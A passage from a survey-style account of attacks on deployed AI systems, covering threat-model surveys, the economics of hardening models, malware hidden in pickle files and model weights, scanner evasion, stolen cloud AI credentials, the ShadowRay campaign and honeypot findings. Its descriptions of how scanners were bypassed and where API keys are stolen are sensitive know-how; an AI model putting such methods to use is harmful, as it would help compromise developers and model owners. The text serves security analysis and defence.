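An attacker also needs some access to the model, and most of the famous experiments assumed a lot of it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions in published attacks with survey answers from 271 people working with AI in industry. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and asked what outsiders could see or change in one of the respondent's projects.

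Outsiders could reach both the model and its inputs in only 4.1% of cases. Goodfellow's team had this access when it made the panda picture. The share rises to 34.6% if the attacker needs only to send inputs, not to see the weights. In a quarter of cases, outsiders had no access to the model, its training data, its inputs or its outputs.

The number of queries allowed differed even more from the research. The right-hand column below shows how many published attacks work without access to the weights, grouped by the fewest queries they needed.

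| Queries open to outsiders | Share of survey participants | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | None |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | None |
| No limit | 15.6% | Not applicable |

The remaining 19.1% of participants did not answer. Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and very few companies set their limit in that range. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would still be possible against the roughly 24% of models that allow more than that, but these are fewer targets than the literature might suggest.

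The published success rates may also be too high. Researchers have reported that attackers without access to a model's weights can succeed more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that such attacks were less effective against commercial cloud services, and attributed the inflated figures to several common mistakes in the research.

In the conference talk *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, Grosse (2024) listed three reasons practitioners had given for regarding adversarial examples as irrelevant: they controlled access to the data, the attack made no sense for their product, or they doubted that anyone would attempt it. Access controls are a real obstacle, but doubt about attackers is only an opinion, which people can sincerely hold without ever having looked for attacks.

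The survey also covers only the access that companies knowingly grant. An intruder with an administrator's password can read a model's weights even if the model accepts no outside queries. Grosse and colleagues warn that their figures may understate the real threat.

### When hardening a model pays for itself

A company may be right to leave its model vulnerable if attacks are rare, and *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) works out when. Hardening a model against adversarial examples usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, because the model stops using weak clues that are often helpful but easy to fake.

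Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans. The model has accuracy A, and a share p of applications come from attackers. An ordinary mistake costs c_n on average, and a mistake that benefits an attacker costs c_a. Hardening the model lowers its accuracy by z.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model. Its expected cost per application is therefore

c_n · (1 − p) · (1 − A) + c_a · p

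The hardened model resists the attacks but makes ordinary mistakes on all applications, including the attackers', at the higher rate 1 − A + z. Its expected cost is

c_n · (1 − p) · (1 − A + z) + c_a · p · (1 − A + z)

The two models cost the same when

c_a · p · (A − z) = c_n · (1 − p) · z

The left side is what the bank saves by stopping attacks, and the right side is what it loses through extra mistakes on honest customers. Hardening is worthwhile only if the left side is larger.

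If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the condition simplifies to z = A · p. With an accuracy of 95% and one application in a hundred coming from an attacker, hardening can lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points before it causes more mistakes than it prevents. In 10,000 applications, the ordinary model makes 495 mistakes on the 9,900 honest ones and misclassifies all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 mistakes. A hardened model with 94.05% accuracy also makes 595.

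The costs are often unequal, however. An honest borrower who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, and a court can help if not. A fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't return it. If a mistake that benefits an attacker costs 100 times as much, the break-even condition becomes

100 × 0.01 × (0.95 − z) = 0.99 × z

which gives z ≈ 0.477. The bank could then lose almost 48 points of accuracy and still break even. In practice, no bank would run a model that was wrong about half its customers, and it would look for another way to stop the fraud. But the example shows how a change in one cost can turn hardening from a bad investment into an excellent one.

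The share of applications that come from attackers, p, affects the decision just as much. If only one application in a million came from an attacker, a mistake on it would have to cost about 10,600 times as much as an ordinary one to justify the bank losing one point of accuracy. Without recorded attacks from which to estimate p, the bank can't tell whether hardening is worth the money.

Most of the simplifications in the formula make hardening look more worthwhile than it is. Attacks don't always succeed against ordinary models, and Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded 33% of the time or less. If a third of the attacks in the equal-cost example worked, hardening would be worthwhile only if it lowered accuracy by less than about 0.28 points.

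The formula also leaves out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues say that training a hardened model can easily take 100 times as much computation. Suppose this raises the cost from $1,000 to $100,000, each mistake costs $1 and hardening lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. With p at 1%, the bank would gain 0.45 cents per application and need to process 22 million applications to recover the extra $99,000. If hardening lowered accuracy by more than 0.95 points, the bank would never recover the money.

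The model treats p as fixed, but attackers choose their targets, so a bank that leaves a profitable flaw open may attract the attacks it had assumed were rare. Raff and colleagues don't include this effect in the model, but they warn that as companies improve their other defences, attacks on AI models will eventually become the easiest option.

The bank could estimate p, the share of applications that come from attackers, by having people check a random sample of the model's decisions. If they found no attacks in 3,000 decisions, the bank could be about 95% confident that p was below 0.1%. This works only if the checkers can recognise an attack.

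Hardening a model does not protect its weights from ransomware, which can encrypt them as easily as any other file. A hospital may use machine learning to detect fraud in its payroll and billing, and an attacker could try to fool the detector. Raff and colleagues observe that criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware instead, because attacking the fraud detector would take a lot of effort for little return.

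### Eight supposedly real attacks

Raff and colleagues also checked whether well-known attacks described as "real-world" really were. They took most of their cases from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and added some prominent research papers. They counted a case as real only if it took place outside academia, targeted an unwilling organisation and involved malicious intent.

| Case | Who was responsible | What happened |
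|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers, who informed the company | Text copied from the product's list of trusted software made malicious files seem harmless |
| Machine translation | Academics | They copied a service's ability in one pair of languages |
| Face-recognition company | Outsiders, who disclosed the flaw | A badly configured service exposed its code and training data |
| Patterned sticker on a hat | Academics | The wearer avoided face recognition |
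| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers, who informed the company | They used data in email headers to build a copy of the model and then fooled the original |
| Chinese government tax office | Criminals | Stolen photos and deepfakes got past face recognition, allowing a $77 million fraud |
| Bing search results | Microsoft, according to Google | Google accused its rival of copying search results, which Microsoft denied |
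| Speaker verification | Academics | A sound played during speech made a system accept the wrong person |

The tax fraud is the only clear crime in the table. The criminals used AI to animate stolen photographs and get past a face-recognition system so they could steal money. It was a serious attack on an AI system in real use, but they had no interest in holding the model for ransom. Raff and colleagues say that fingerprints, or a cryptographic key issued in person, would have made the fraud much harder.

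Several of the academic attacks would have made little sense as crimes. A thief copying a translation service with more than 100 languages would have to repeat the process more than 5,000 times to get every language pair, and might find it easier to build a new service. Wearing a hat with a large printed pattern would draw attention to a person trying to avoid it.

Cylance is the strongest case for taking such attacks seriously. Anyone can buy an antivirus product and study it at home for as long as they like, and malware authors have an obvious reason to do so. Raff and colleagues regard hardening as one of the few workable defences for antivirus products, though their paper advises most companies against it.

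The selection of the eight cases makes real attacks look rarer than they were, because it excluded cases in which people had fooled a model by hand, such as the corruption of Tay. Apruzzese and colleagues found that criminals usually work this way. The eight cases support the conclusion that criminals had seldom, if ever, used the algorithms from the research literature, but they don't show that criminals left AI systems alone.

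### Attacks that nobody noticed or reported

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and counted only 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from failures to follow established security and privacy practices, which fits Schneier's view that the ordinary software is the weak point. The count can't be used to calculate an attack rate, because nobody knows how many AI systems were in use or how many attacks failed. It does establish that attacks on AI systems were happening outside laboratories, and Bieringer and colleagues cited such evidence in December 2024 when they proposed their incident-reporting scheme.

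The list may be short partly because most attacks go unnoticed or unreported. An adversarial example triggers no alarm when it fools a model, and a company whose weights are copied still has the original, so it may not notice the theft. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a study based on interviews with industry professionals, cites earlier research with 72 participants, which found that people who build models had low awareness of security and privacy threats and gave priority to making their products work.

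There is also some evidence that practitioners don't know how many attacks they miss. In the survey of 271 people, Grosse and her co-authors asked participants to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers averaged 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Random answers would have produced much the same result, and the researchers dropped the question from their analysis.

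Reports that do reach the public often lack detail. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* says they omit crucial information about the company and the AI application, which prevents a thorough investigation of the attackers' motives. Companies have good reasons to withhold such details, which might embarrass them or help the next attacker.

Ransomware is much harder to hide than some other attacks, because the attackers have to tell the victim about it to get paid. If criminals had been encrypting models for ransom between 2018 and 2024, the owners would have known at once. They might have paid quietly, or reported an ordinary ransomware attack without mentioning that a model was among the lost files. The second is quite likely, because ransomware such as Conti encrypted nearly everything it could reach. A campaign aimed specifically at models would have been harder to conceal, because security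 companies collect and examine ransomware, and a program designed to look for model files would have stood out.

Under-reporting also doesn't explain well why defenders who were looking for attacks found few gradient-based ones. Experts at the phishing-detection company reviewed thousands of suspicious samples a month and did find attacks, most of them simple, though they may have missed pages that fooled the detector completely. The public record could be missing many cases of stolen weights and subtle manipulation, and no one has a reliable way to estimate how many.

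### Attacks without gradients

The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients has held up, but partly because it has been repeated. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) examines systems that use machine learning to detect intruders on a network. It states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than reporting a new search. It also gives reasons to expect such attacks to be rare. Outsiders can't normally query these systems, and the measurements the systems rely on are closely linked, so changing one may unavoidably change others. The paper considers simple changes to network traffic more practical because they require no knowledge of the model.

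A model can be vulnerable even to attackers who don't compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a deployed detector with a method that uses gradients to decide which parts of a file to change, then tries many candidate changes and keeps the best. In response to the slogan that attackers don't use calculus, the paper argues that an attacker could follow nearly the same procedure without gradients by picking the candidates at random. This would take more attempts, because the gradient mainly shows where a change matters most.

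Whether a criminal can make those attempts depends on the system. Facebook's layered filter would probably block someone who sent thousands of slightly different messages. A malware author with a copy of an antivirus program can test as many versions of the malware as a home computer can handle, and the program's maker will see none of the failures.

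## Malware hidden inside model files, from 2022

Attackers can also hide malware in a model's file without fooling the model. The malware targets the computer that loads the file, while the model may still answer questions correctly.

### Why opening a model can run a program

A model in a computer's memory consists of weights and objects such as layers and settings. Saving the model turns all of this into a string of bytes, and loading it reverses the process. Python, the main language for AI work, has a built-in module for this called pickle. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and a small interpreter inside Python runs them one by one.

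The interpreter has about 70 instructions, according to *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022). Most of them only move values around, but a few can fetch almost any Python function and run it. Harmless models need this, for example to call the function that turns raw bytes back into a grid of weights. But the interpreter doesn't check what a function does, so it can also run one that deletes a folder. Programmers have long known about this danger, and *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about it back to 2011.

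Other formats hold only numbers. Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public repository of models, released one called SafeTensors in September 2022. It stores a model's weights and has no instruction for calling a function, so loading the file can't start a program.

The HDF5 files of Keras, another AI library, consist mostly of numbers, but a designer can add a custom "Lambda" layer that contains code. Experts disagree on whether ONNX and NumPy files are safe. Wickens and his co-authors list both as able to run code, while Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) rate them as safe in *Models Are Codes*.

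Pickle remains common because it is convenient and can store almost any Python object. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model. People downloaded repositories that offered only pickle models more than 400 million times a month.

### Ransomware in the last bits of the weights

In December 2022, Wickens, Janus and Bonner of HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, published a proof of concept in which loading a model started real ransomware. They scattered the ransomware across the roughly 44 megabytes of weights in ResNet18, a small image classifier, because antivirus software might recognise it if it were stored in one piece.

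Each weight in ResNet18 takes up 32 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent e, which sets the rough size, and the remaining 23 hold a whole number f that supplies the finer detail:

w = ±(1 + f / 2²³) × 2^e

The last bits of f matter about as little as the last digits of a long decimal. In HiddenLayer's example, a weight is −0.0078125, which is −2⁻⁷, so f is zero. Changing the last eight bits from zeros to ones makes f equal to 255, and the weight becomes

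−(1 + 255 / 8,388,608) × 0.0078125 ≈ −0.0078127375

The weight has changed by about 0.00000024, or 0.003% of its value. If the model multiplies the weight by an input of 1, the result changes by the same amount.

A model adds up many such results, so the changes could accumulate. Each unit in ResNet18's largest layer has 4,608 weights. If all of them were this size, every input were 1 and every change went in the same direction, the total would move by only about 0.001. In practice most of the changes cancel out, because the bits of a ransomware program are unrelated to what the weights do. The changes to the panda picture worked because the attacker had chosen the direction of each one.

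The space available is easy to work out. If an attacker uses the last b bits of n weights, the hidden program can take up n × b / 8 bytes. The largest layer of ResNet18 has 2,359,296 weights, so using three bits of each gives

2,359,296 × 3 / 8 = 884,736 bytes

Using eight bits of each weight gives about 2.4 megabytes. The boiler company's model has 8 billion weights, so even one bit in each would provide a gigabyte. But its weights are only 16 bits long. In the common 16-bit format with ten bits for f, changing the last bit can alter a weight by up to 0.1%, so an attacker can use fewer bits in each one.

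Other researchers had already hidden malware in weights. *EvilModel* (2021) describes StegoNet, an earlier project that also replaced the last bits. The method worked well in large models, but the performance of small ones dropped sharply as the hidden program grew. The EvilModel researchers instead overwrote entire weights that had little effect on the output. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports that they hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in one model, which lowered its accuracy by about 1%. Janus told Dark Reading, in *Machine Learning Models*, that the altered ResNet18's accuracy was "not visibly affected". She gave no figure, but the other experiments make her claim plausible.

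Bits hidden in weights can't run by themselves, so the HiddenLayer team added a short script to the pickle part of the file. When PyTorch, a widely used AI library, loaded the model, the script reassembled the hidden bits into a program and used a checksum to confirm that it was intact. The script then ran the program in memory, without saving a file that antivirus software could scan. On a Windows 10 test computer, the program launched Quantum, ransomware that criminals were using at the time.

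The researchers describe results for only one scanner, Fickling, a free tool that inspects pickle files. It recognised three common ways of starting the script. When the researchers used a lesser-known function in Python's standard library instead, Fickling gave only the warnings it gives for any normal PyTorch model. They reported the gap before publishing. HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning is the New Launchpad for Ransomware* also claims that the attack evaded antivirus software and tools that watch for suspicious behaviour, but does not name the products. HiddenLayer sells a model scanner, so this claim needs independent confirmation.

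The team also tried to detect the hidden program statistically, with limited success. Detection typically worked on plain scripts and often failed once they encrypted the program, because the last bits of ordinary weights look random too. But they found that setting the last bits to zero did little harm to the model, and this would destroy a program hidden there even if nobody had detected it. A malicious script in the pickle instructions would remain, and it could download malware from the internet instead. Attackers therefore don't need to hide a program in the weights, and the unsafe file format is the more serious weakness.

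### What researchers found on Hugging Face

Zhao and colleagues carried out one of the largest scholarly searches for malicious models. Working with the Chinese financial company Ant Group, they scanned a copy of Hugging Face containing 705,991 model repositories and found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The malicious files were published between March 2022 and June 2024. The team also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets.

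Many of the files gave an attacker remote control by making the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and wait for commands. Others stole information. One dataset script took passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, and another sent out details of the computer and its running programs. Zhao and colleagues did not report ransomware as one of the main kinds of behaviour.

Some of the 91 were researchers' experiments that did no direct harm. Zhao and colleagues identified these by reading the code, but a creator's intentions aren't always clear from the code. One account had published ten malicious models labelled "for research use", with warnings not to download them. The models still connected to outside servers, with addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. A careless researcher might have made them, or a criminal might have added the label as cover. Fewer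 than 91 of the files in the scan were therefore criminal, but the exact number is uncertain.

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports a smaller scan with another tool, ModelTracer, which found 14 malicious models among 12,793, or about one in 900. The two scans used different samples and methods, so the difference in their rates does not show that malicious models became more common.

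Security companies often publish much larger numbers. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models by April 2025. These are warnings about what a file could do, and many may be harmless. In Zhao's study, one ordinary Python function accounted for 91% of the potentially dangerous functions in models and dataset scripts, and the team found no malicious use of it.

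In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that had evaded the site's own checks, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'*. The attackers had slightly damaged the pickle files so that the scanner failed to analyse them, but Python follows a pickle file's instructions in order and could run the malware before it reached the damage. The journalist Kumar Hemant wrote that Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and improved its scanner. In 2026 Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* described more malicious files on the site, including PyTorch models that ran system commands when somebody loaded them.

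The most conspicuous case used a malicious script rather than a malicious model file. In May 2026 an impostor copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a real model, into a new Hugging Face repository and told users to run an accompanying script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts. The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository.

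None of these reports names a person or company whose computer was infected. Pradhan and colleagues write of "successful attacks" through model repositories but don't identify a victim. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* states that nobody had yet reported a compromise from the two damaged-pickle models. The evidence shows that people repeatedly published working malware where AI developers would find it, but the evidence of actual harm is much weaker. However, a victim of a password stealer might never connect the theft with a model that seemed to work properly.

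### How well the defences work

Hugging Face states in *Malware Scanning* that it scans every file whenever a repository changes and warns users about unsafe files. It also shows results from outside scanners, including VirusTotal since October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025). *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that Hugging Face usually flags a suspicious model but leaves it online for users to download at their own risk.

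Many scanners check model files against a list of dangerous functions. Attackers can get around such a list by using a function that isn't on it, as the HiddenLayer team did. PyTorch's restricted loader, which became the default in version 2.6, instead allows only functions on a short list of safe ones. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each AI library's code to produce a separate list of allowed functions for that library.

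Two studies measured how often these tools failed. Kellas and colleagues tested them on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for testing, and 252 harmless ones. Pradhan and colleagues tested them on 3,000 harmless models and 3,000 malicious ones built with three new attacks. All three attacks depend on extra code that the victim obtains along with the model.

| Tool | Malicious models missed (Kellas) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (Kellas) | Malicious models missed (Pradhan) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (Pradhan) |
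|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% | 100% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 94.5% |
| ModelTracer | 47.6% | 0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| PickleBall | 0% | 20.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The miss rates in Pradhan's study are closer to a worst case than to everyday performance, because the team designed the attacks to evade scanners. Fickling caught every attack, but it also flagged nearly every harmless model, so its warnings would be of little help. The restricted loader missed only attacks in which the victim had first installed a tampered software package. This is a weakness, but an attacker can exploit it only after persuading the victim to install malicious software.

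Even a modest rate of false alarms is a problem when malicious models are rare. If ModelScan checked a million models, one in 7,800 of them malicious, with the error rates from Kellas's study, it would catch about 114 of the 128 malicious models and also flag some 63,000 harmless ones. Only about one warning in 550 would be genuine. The real proportion would probably differ, because Kellas and colleagues tested only pickle models. Still, users who see mostly false alarms may learn to ignore warnings.

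The restricted loader also refuses to open some harmless models. All 95 harmless models it blocked in Kellas's study came from four libraries that use functions the loader does not allow. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models, 15.4% had at least one model it would not open. Some libraries switch the loader off so that their models will work, which leaves users relying on scanners again.

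Janus recommends that publishers sign their models. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing even one bit of one weight changes the fingerprint, so signing can reveal tampering that statistical tests miss. But a valid signature proves only that the file is the one the signer published. The impostor who copied OpenAI's description could have signed the fake repository with their own key, and only users who checked for OpenAI's key would have noticed.

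SafeTensors deals with the cause by leaving instructions out of the file. An attacker could still hide a program in the last bits of the weights, but loading the file would not run it. The format protects only its own file, and developers often publish fine-tuned versions of SafeTensors models with an extra pickle file that records the training settings. Kellas and colleagues observed this with versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Converting old models can also be risky. HiddenLayer showed that a malicious PyTorch model could let an attacker impersonate the automated service that converts models to SafeTensors and propose changes to other people's repositories.

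The boiler company could avoid most of this danger by loading only SafeTensors files and not running any scripts that came with them. If it needed a pickle model, it could open the file on an isolated computer with no passwords or customer data, so malware would have little to steal or encrypt.

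## Break-ins through the servers and tools that run AI, from 2023

A company that loads only safe model files can still be broken into if its server accepts commands from anyone on the internet. The software that trains and runs models has flaws and insecure settings, like any other software, and by early 2024 criminals were exploiting them on a large scale. The break-ins let them use the processors, steal passwords and often reach the model files.

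### From an old website flaw to a stolen AI account

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who first broke into a web server running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They used a flaw listed in the CVE catalogue since 2021. From there they obtained credentials for the owner's cloud account.

Cloud providers rent out language models and charge for the text a model reads and writes. The intruders had a script that could check stolen credentials against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the attack on Amazon's service, they sent requests containing a deliberate mistake. If the service returned an error about the mistake instead of refusing access, the credentials worked. The intruders also checked whether the account owner was recording questions sent to the models.

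Brucato believes the attackers planned to sell the access. Their script referred to a reverse proxy, a program that forwards questions from many customers to the models using the stolen credentials. The customers never see the credentials, and the account's owner is charged for every answer.

Brucato calculates the worst case for Claude 2, an Anthropic model that Amazon offered at an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Amazon allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, and the calculation assumes four regions:

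(500,000 / 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

A real bill would almost certainly be smaller, because the thieves would need enough customers to use the full allowance every minute of the day. At 1% of the allowance, the owner would lose about $461 a day, which a large company might not notice for weeks. Thieves who used the full allowance would also lock the owner out of the model without touching any files.

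The victim may have been a decoy, since Brucato mentions the logging in "our setup". But there is separate evidence that people sell such access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a lawsuit the company filed in Virginia in December 2024 against a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, members altered what its AI services would do and resold access, along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. These are one party's allegations, although they concern abuse of its own services.

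### ShadowRay

The largest recorded campaign exploited Ray, a free program that spreads AI work across a cluster of connected machines. A big model may not fit on one machine, so engineers submit jobs, which can be any program, and Ray runs them on whichever machines have room.

In late 2023 researchers reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth let anyone who could reach Ray's control page run a job without a password. Anyscale considered this a feature because its documentation told users to keep clusters on a closed network. The CVE catalogue therefore marked the flaw as "disputed", despite its severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Many security scanners skip disputed entries.

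Anyscale reasonably argued that running code isn't a flaw in a program built to do so. But many users hadn't read the warning, and some popular templates for installing Ray could open the control page to the internet by default. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024, reported the resulting break-ins and named the flaw ShadowRay.

Most of the hijacked clusters that Oligo's researchers identified were running cryptocurrency miners or programs that let an intruder run commands remotely. Mining earns digital currency by doing huge numbers of calculations, and it is much more attractive to attackers when the victim pays for the machines. One attacker had ranked 148th among 3,216 miners in a shared pool.

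In November 2025, Oligo's researchers found different attackers exploiting the same flaw. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that spread by itself, with each hijacked cluster searching for others.

| | Reported in March 2024 | Reported in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ray servers open to the internet | A few thousand | More than 230,000, including some decoys |
| Break-ins found | Hundreds of clusters | No total given |
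| Main activity | Mining | Mining, plus attempts to overload websites |
| Evidence of theft | Password files | Credentials for a company's database |
| Also within the intruders' reach | Models, databases, keys for paid services | Models, source code, datasets, cloud credentials |

The 230,000 figure counts servers that an attacker could find, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed break-ins on only some of them. The "hundreds of clusters" from 2024 is a firmer number. That number is consistent with the thousands of servers in the report's title because each cluster contains many machines.

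MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the campaign from September 2023, but this start date is uncertain and appears to come from Oligo Security's own report, not an independent source. The first miner that Oligo's researchers noticed dated from 21 February 2024. They chose the earlier date because an internet address connected with the case had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023. The open connection shows that somebody could have broken in by then, but Oligo says only that the breach "might have started" that early.

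Its estimate of almost a billion dollars is for the value of the hijacked computing power, and the miners probably earned far less. The most expensive machines rented for up to $858,480 a year, so renting about 1,165 of them for a year at that price would cost a billion dollars.

The intruders in 2025 worked to keep their access. Their scripts took about 60% of a cluster's processors, enough to earn money while leaving the owner's work running. They named the miner after a routine system service and hid its use of graphics processors from Ray's display, which showed 0%. They also shut down miners that rival gangs had installed and blocked the rivals' payment pools. After GitLab, a site for sharing code, removed their account on 5 November, they moved to its competitor GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they had another account within two hours.

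Lumelsky and Elbaz say that renting one A100, a graphics processor common in AI work, costs $3 to $4 an hour. That is between $26,000 and $35,000 a year for each processor. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand active machines.

The intruders could have reached models in both campaigns. In 2025, one server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Neither report documents a model leaving the victim's network. Oligo's 2024 report mentions ransomware only as something the intruders could have used on the databases.

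### Decoys that look like model servers

Companies that run their own models often use Ollama, which loads a model and answers questions, or LiteLLM, which passes questions on to models from several providers. Security companies have set up decoys that look like careless installations of these programs.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, report 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. They describe a supply chain in which automated scanners find open model servers, other machines test which ones give useful answers, and an online marketplace sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Sellers of stolen access can afford these discounts because the victims pay for the computing.

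The evidence connecting these stages is partly timing. Machines tied to the marketplace typically ran their tests two to eight hours after public scans. The same people may have run both the scans and the tests, or the marketplace's operators may have just read the scan results. Cohen and Fogel allow for either. Timing alone doesn't establish that any particular victim's model was put up for sale.

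GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports a larger total, 91,403 sessions on Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. But 80,469 of them, or 88%, came from two internet addresses over eleven days, so session counts are a poor guide to the number of attackers. The visitors mostly typed "hi" or asked how many states there are in the United States, probably to learn which model was answering without setting off an alarm.

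One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses falls within the range that Cohen and Fogel attribute to the marketplace, so both companies may have recorded the same operation. Adding the two reports' totals would probably count some attackers twice.

GreyNoise found another campaign on its decoys that tried to make servers contact outside machines. It judged that the operators were probably security researchers or people hunting for flaws to report for a reward. They used tools common among researchers. GreyNoise considered the pair of busy addresses more dangerous because it had already seen them exploit more than 200 other flaws.

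Decoys that let intruders go further give better evidence of what attackers want. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that intruders repeatedly installed cryptocurrency miners and, on LiteLLM decoys, also tried to get the master key. LiteLLM keeps this key in memory, where an ordinary password-stealing program might not look, so the intruders queried the running LiteLLM program for it directly. A single LiteLLM installation can hold the owner's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, so an intruder can steal several at once.

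Such attacks require knowledge of AI software, but not of machine learning. The intruders knew where LiteLLM stored a password, just as other thieves know where a browser stores one. On another decoy, they hid a miner in a folder named after Claude Code, an AI programming tool, where an administrator would expect unfamiliar files.

Some attackers use stolen models themselves instead of reselling them, much as others use hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its decoys, and describes attackers who used hijacked models to run their own AI agents against other targets. The model's owner pays for such an attack and may also appear to be its source. Attackers were exploiting a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its public disclosure, so a company that installs updates once a month could be attacked before it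 installs the fix.

### Tampered packages

Attackers can also get in through packages, the ready-made pieces of software that AI developers download from public collections and use to build their systems. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker takes over a package or publishes an imitation, and the next developer to install it runs the attacker's code. A routine update could let an intruder into the boiler company even if its server were closed to the internet.

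A malicious package poses a similar danger to a malicious model file, but it doesn't have to contain a model. A developer's computer is a good target because it often holds keys for cloud accounts, code repositories and AI services. Wiz reports that recent supply-chain attacks hid malicious files in the same Claude Code folder that the intruder used on its decoy. This suggests that the attackers expected to reach machines where people use AI tools. Wiz doesn't name the packages or any victims.

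Attackers can also use credentials stolen in one break-in to carry out another. The hijacked Ray clusters held Hugging Face tokens that would have let a thief replace a company's published models. Anyone who then downloaded one of those models could have received malware that appeared to come from the company. Oligo's researchers reported this possibility but did not say that anyone had used the tokens this way.

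### IBM's tests and the ClearML decoy

Many companies keep their datasets and models on a platform where engineers can train, store and deploy models. Brett Hawkins and Chris Thompson of X-Force Red, an IBM team that tests security by attacking systems, examined three of these platforms. Their paper, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, describes a different way to break into each.

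| Platform | How the attacker gets credentials | What the attacker copies |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning | Tricks a data scientist into approving a login | Models |
| BigML | Finds a key that somebody left in public code | Private datasets |
| Google's Vertex AI | Infects one computer and moves on to an engineer's | Models |

An attacker who has the credentials can easily list and download models, because the platforms let authorised users do both and a thief using a valid login is hard to distinguish from the employee it belongs to. Hawkins and Thompson wrote a tool that does this on all three platforms. They released it publicly so that companies could practise detecting such thefts, but criminals can download it too.

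The tests show that a single employee's login can be enough to steal every model that employee can reach. Hawkins and Thompson also found a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms, which suggests that a theft could go unnoticed. But every scenario starts after the credentials have been stolen, and the people using them were testers. Hawkins and Thompson claim that criminals were developing private toolkits for such attacks, and list extortion over private models and data as a likely motive, but they give no example of either.

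To find out whether real attackers were interested in these platforms, HiddenLayer set up decoys, including one running ClearML, a program for managing machine-learning projects. Visitors needed only a username to log in. Evans (2024), in *AI System Reconnaissance*, describes a visitor who arrived one morning through FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected machines, then logged in and looked around a few times within about an hour. A search for ClearML on FOFA returned more than 3,000 results.

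Evans saw no sign that the visitor tried to reach other systems or do any damage. He infers from the search engine that the visitor was looking for ClearML or something like it, which is plausible, but a curious student could have done the same. He calls the evidence "not entirely conclusive". A summary on HiddenLayer's website says less cautiously that an outsider "intentionally targeted this platform".

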